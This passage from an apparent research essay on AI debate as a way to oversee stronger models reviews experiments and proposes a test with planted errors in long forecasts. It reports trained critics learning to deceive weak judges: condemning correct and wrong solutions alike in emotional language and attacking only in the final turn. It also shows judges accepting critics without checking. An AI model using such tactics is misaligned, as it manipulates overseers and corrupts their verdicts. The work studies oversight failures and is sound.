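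In a project by Wells and colleagues, published in July 2026, solutions to competition problems became more accurate during training. But the critics learned to condemn correct and incorrect solutions alike in harsh, emotional language, and the weak judge increasingly believed them. In the longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed that a solution was correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. These results come from a single set of training runs. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that the debaters had nearly mastered the problems at the start, and think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how long the debaters could reason.

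Solutions could improve while verdicts got worse because training needs only a reward that is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. If a misled judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution is still four times as likely to be rewarded, so the solver keeps learning to produce correct ones. Someone who relied on that judge's verdicts, however, would reject 80% of the correct solutions. Debate may therefore remain useful for training even with a dishonest critic that would make the verdict in a live debate about a treaty unreliable.

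These critics also make obfuscated arguments harder to expose. An honest debater can only say that such an argument has a flaw somewhere, and if training teaches critics to say this about every argument, the claim is no longer evidence of a flaw.

In another experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained critics using the true answers, but this did not solve the problem either. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

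### Whether the critic needs training

If training teaches critics bad habits, developers might prefer an untrained critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 using best-of-N selection, a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and a weaker judge scored the results. Picking the highest-scoring of N solutions simulates a solver trained to win, and picking the most damaging critique simulates a trained critic.

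The main experiments used 28 problems in coding, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the coding problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Using the most damaging of ten critics instead of an ordinary one made no significant difference. Adding replies helped with the puzzles and the coding but lowered accuracy on the formal proofs.

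Brown-Cohen and Kenton reached the opposite conclusion about critics. In their preliminary runs, an untrained critic did no better than no critic, and they consider training both sides essential. Both findings could be right, because a solver can learn what a fixed critic tends to miss over a long training run, but picking the best of ten or twenty solutions gives it little chance to do so. Arcadia Alignment accepts that its selection may have been too weak to show a benefit, and that random variation could have hidden a small one. If so, an untrained critic would do worst against a solver that has had time to learn how to hide flaws.

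In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako found that choosing the best of four speeches particularly helped debate on visual puzzles. Such results can show where training might help, though Elasky and Nakasako called the implications speculative.

Arcadia Alignment's debaters could not reason privately before writing, so the critic often named several supposed flaws and withdrew them before it found a real one. Arcadia Alignment expects the judge to be very suspicious by that point, even if the last objection is correct. An honest opponent of an obfuscated argument would have the same problem, so a debater that has to search a long forecast for its weak step should do so in private.

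### Whether judges check what critics tell them

In most of these experiments the judge was a weaker AI model, so the results also depend on how the judge responds to criticism. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this without any training. A strong model solved a coding problem or visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. In the comparison condition, the judge received only the solver's explanation. The judges' scores weighted correct and incorrect solutions equally.

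Debate raised scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and had no significant effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism. In one of the pairs where debate had no significant effect, the judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after a one-sided explanation, but in only 31% after a debate, when it mostly summarised what the critic had said.

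Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics and found that debate helped in five of eight combinations of models and subjects. Some of that gain depends on what debate is compared with. On mathematics, one judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after a one-sided explanation, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. The one-sided explanation had misled the judge, and the critic mainly corrected for that.

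Even in successful pairs, the judges relied heavily on the critic. One judge labelled about 88% of solutions correctly when the critic was right and only 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop is probably due to harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was largely accepting the critic's verdict without checking it. This reliance matters for obfuscated arguments because most of the critics' mistakes were failures to object to a wrong answer. If a critic accepts a long forecast because it can't find the flaw, the judge will probably accept it too.

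The earlier paper rightly states that the concern about obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to its debates, since they involve no recursion. But this also means the debates offer no reassurance about such arguments. The critic could agree with the solver, and Elasky and colleagues accept that the setup is not adversarial. They also found that rounds after the critic's opening statement added nothing, although debaters in recursive debate would use those rounds to track down the flaw in an argument.

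### Errors in forecasts outside debate

None of the experiments described so far planted a flaw in a long argument or used forecasting questions. Work on AI forecasters outside debate comes somewhat closer to these conditions.

*The Forecast Critic* (2025) tested whether AI models notice errors that researchers had added to forecasts of a quantity over time. The models were good at spotting unrealistic trends and fairly good at spotting sudden spikes. They struggled when the whole forecast had been stretched or compressed, which human experts found easy to spot. A stretched forecast is slightly wrong almost everywhere, much like a multi-step argument in which a debater has exaggerated every step. Current models might do better in a debate, because they are well ahead of those tested and an opponent could point out the errors.

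An opponent also has to know which step to question. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to predict the factual questions on which a set of AI forecasts would differ. They compared the predictions with the actual disagreements among up to 30 forecasts of each of 15 events on Metaculus and nine forecasts of each of 59 basketball games. The predicted questions matched the real ones less often than if the researchers had paired the two lists at random. For one game, a model expected its forecasts to differ over free throws, but they differed over how often one team had forced errors in an earlier game.

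On the Metaculus questions, a small model wrote the forecasts, and a different model made the predictions without the search results used in the forecasts. In the basketball test, the same model did both, using the same reports. The experiment also suggests that an honest debater could have several copies of itself forecast the treaty separately, compare their reasoning, and start with the steps on which they disagree. This would not help against a false step that appears in every copy's reasoning.

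Copies of a model may all accept a false step if they share a false memory. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that AI forecasts differed from market prices mainly because the models confidently misremembered facts, and less because they lacked knowledge. If both debaters believe that B closed a chip factory that is still open, neither will object to a forecast that depends on it.

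### A direct test on forecasts

A direct test would introduce errors into long forecasts and measure how often honest debaters can get a judge to reject them. Nobody has published one, but most of the parts exist. The researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Collect forecasts of several hundred events that have since happened or failed to happen. The models and documents behind each forecast must predate the outcome.
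2. Write each forecast as a chain of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. Using the same forecasts at every length keeps the effect of length separate from the difficulty of the question.
3. Have a separate system make altered copies, changing one step a lot in some and every step a little in others.
4. Give two copies of one model the same documents. In half of the debates, the dishonest debater presents an altered chain and the honest one attacks it. In the other half, the honest debater presents the original and the dishonest one attacks.
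5. Have a weaker model or a person decide, and report the accuracy of the verdicts separately for each length and each kind of alteration.

The two kinds of alteration should change the total by the same amount, as in the eight-step treaty examples, where each raised it from 27% to 50%. Some alterations could also be errors of the kind models make when recalling facts. The researchers could plant errors both in steps where separate forecasts agree and in steps where they differ.

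The fourth stage is needed because a judge who rejected every long forecast would appear perfect if the dishonest debater always presented the chain. It also tests dishonest attacks on sound forecasts, the kind of attack that critics in the mathematics experiments learned to make. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns against treating an explanation's length as a sign of quality, so both sides should get the same number of words.

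Before any debates, the researchers should use the outcomes to check that the original forecasts are better than the altered ones, because an alteration might accidentally correct a mistake. If such events happen 27% of the time, a sample of about 60 forecast events would be enough for forecasts of 27% to beat forecasts of 50% by two standard errors on the Brier score.

The table shows the share of debates an honest attacker would win under the original recursive rules if one step is wrong and the judge always recognises the error when the debate reaches that step.

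| Steps in the chain | Attacker guesses | Attacker picks the right half 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90% |
| 4 | 25% | 81% |
| 8 | 13% | 73% |
| 16 | 6% | 66% |
| 32 | 3% | 59% |

Reliably telling 73% from 59% takes about 180 debates at each length, each on a separate question. Using untrained debaters would make this fairly cheap, but they might not be good enough at deception for the result to mean much. Arcadia Alignment's selection method cost about $500 a question, so 180 questions at one length would cost about $90,000. The researchers could then repeat the test with the rules of prover-estimator debate and of Li and colleagues. Most events that have resolved since the models' training ended would be only months after the forecast, so even a good result would leave doubts about five-year questions.

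The most informative addition would be a second set of debates in which the researchers tell the honest debater which steps they altered. If it wins these debates at every length but loses the long ones when it has to find the error itself, obfuscation is causing the losses, and better rules might help. If it loses even when it knows where the error is, the judge can't recognise the error, and rules that help debaters find flaws won't help. Given how probabilities multiply along a chain, a single wrong step would probably give the first result, and slight exaggeration of every step would probably give the second.
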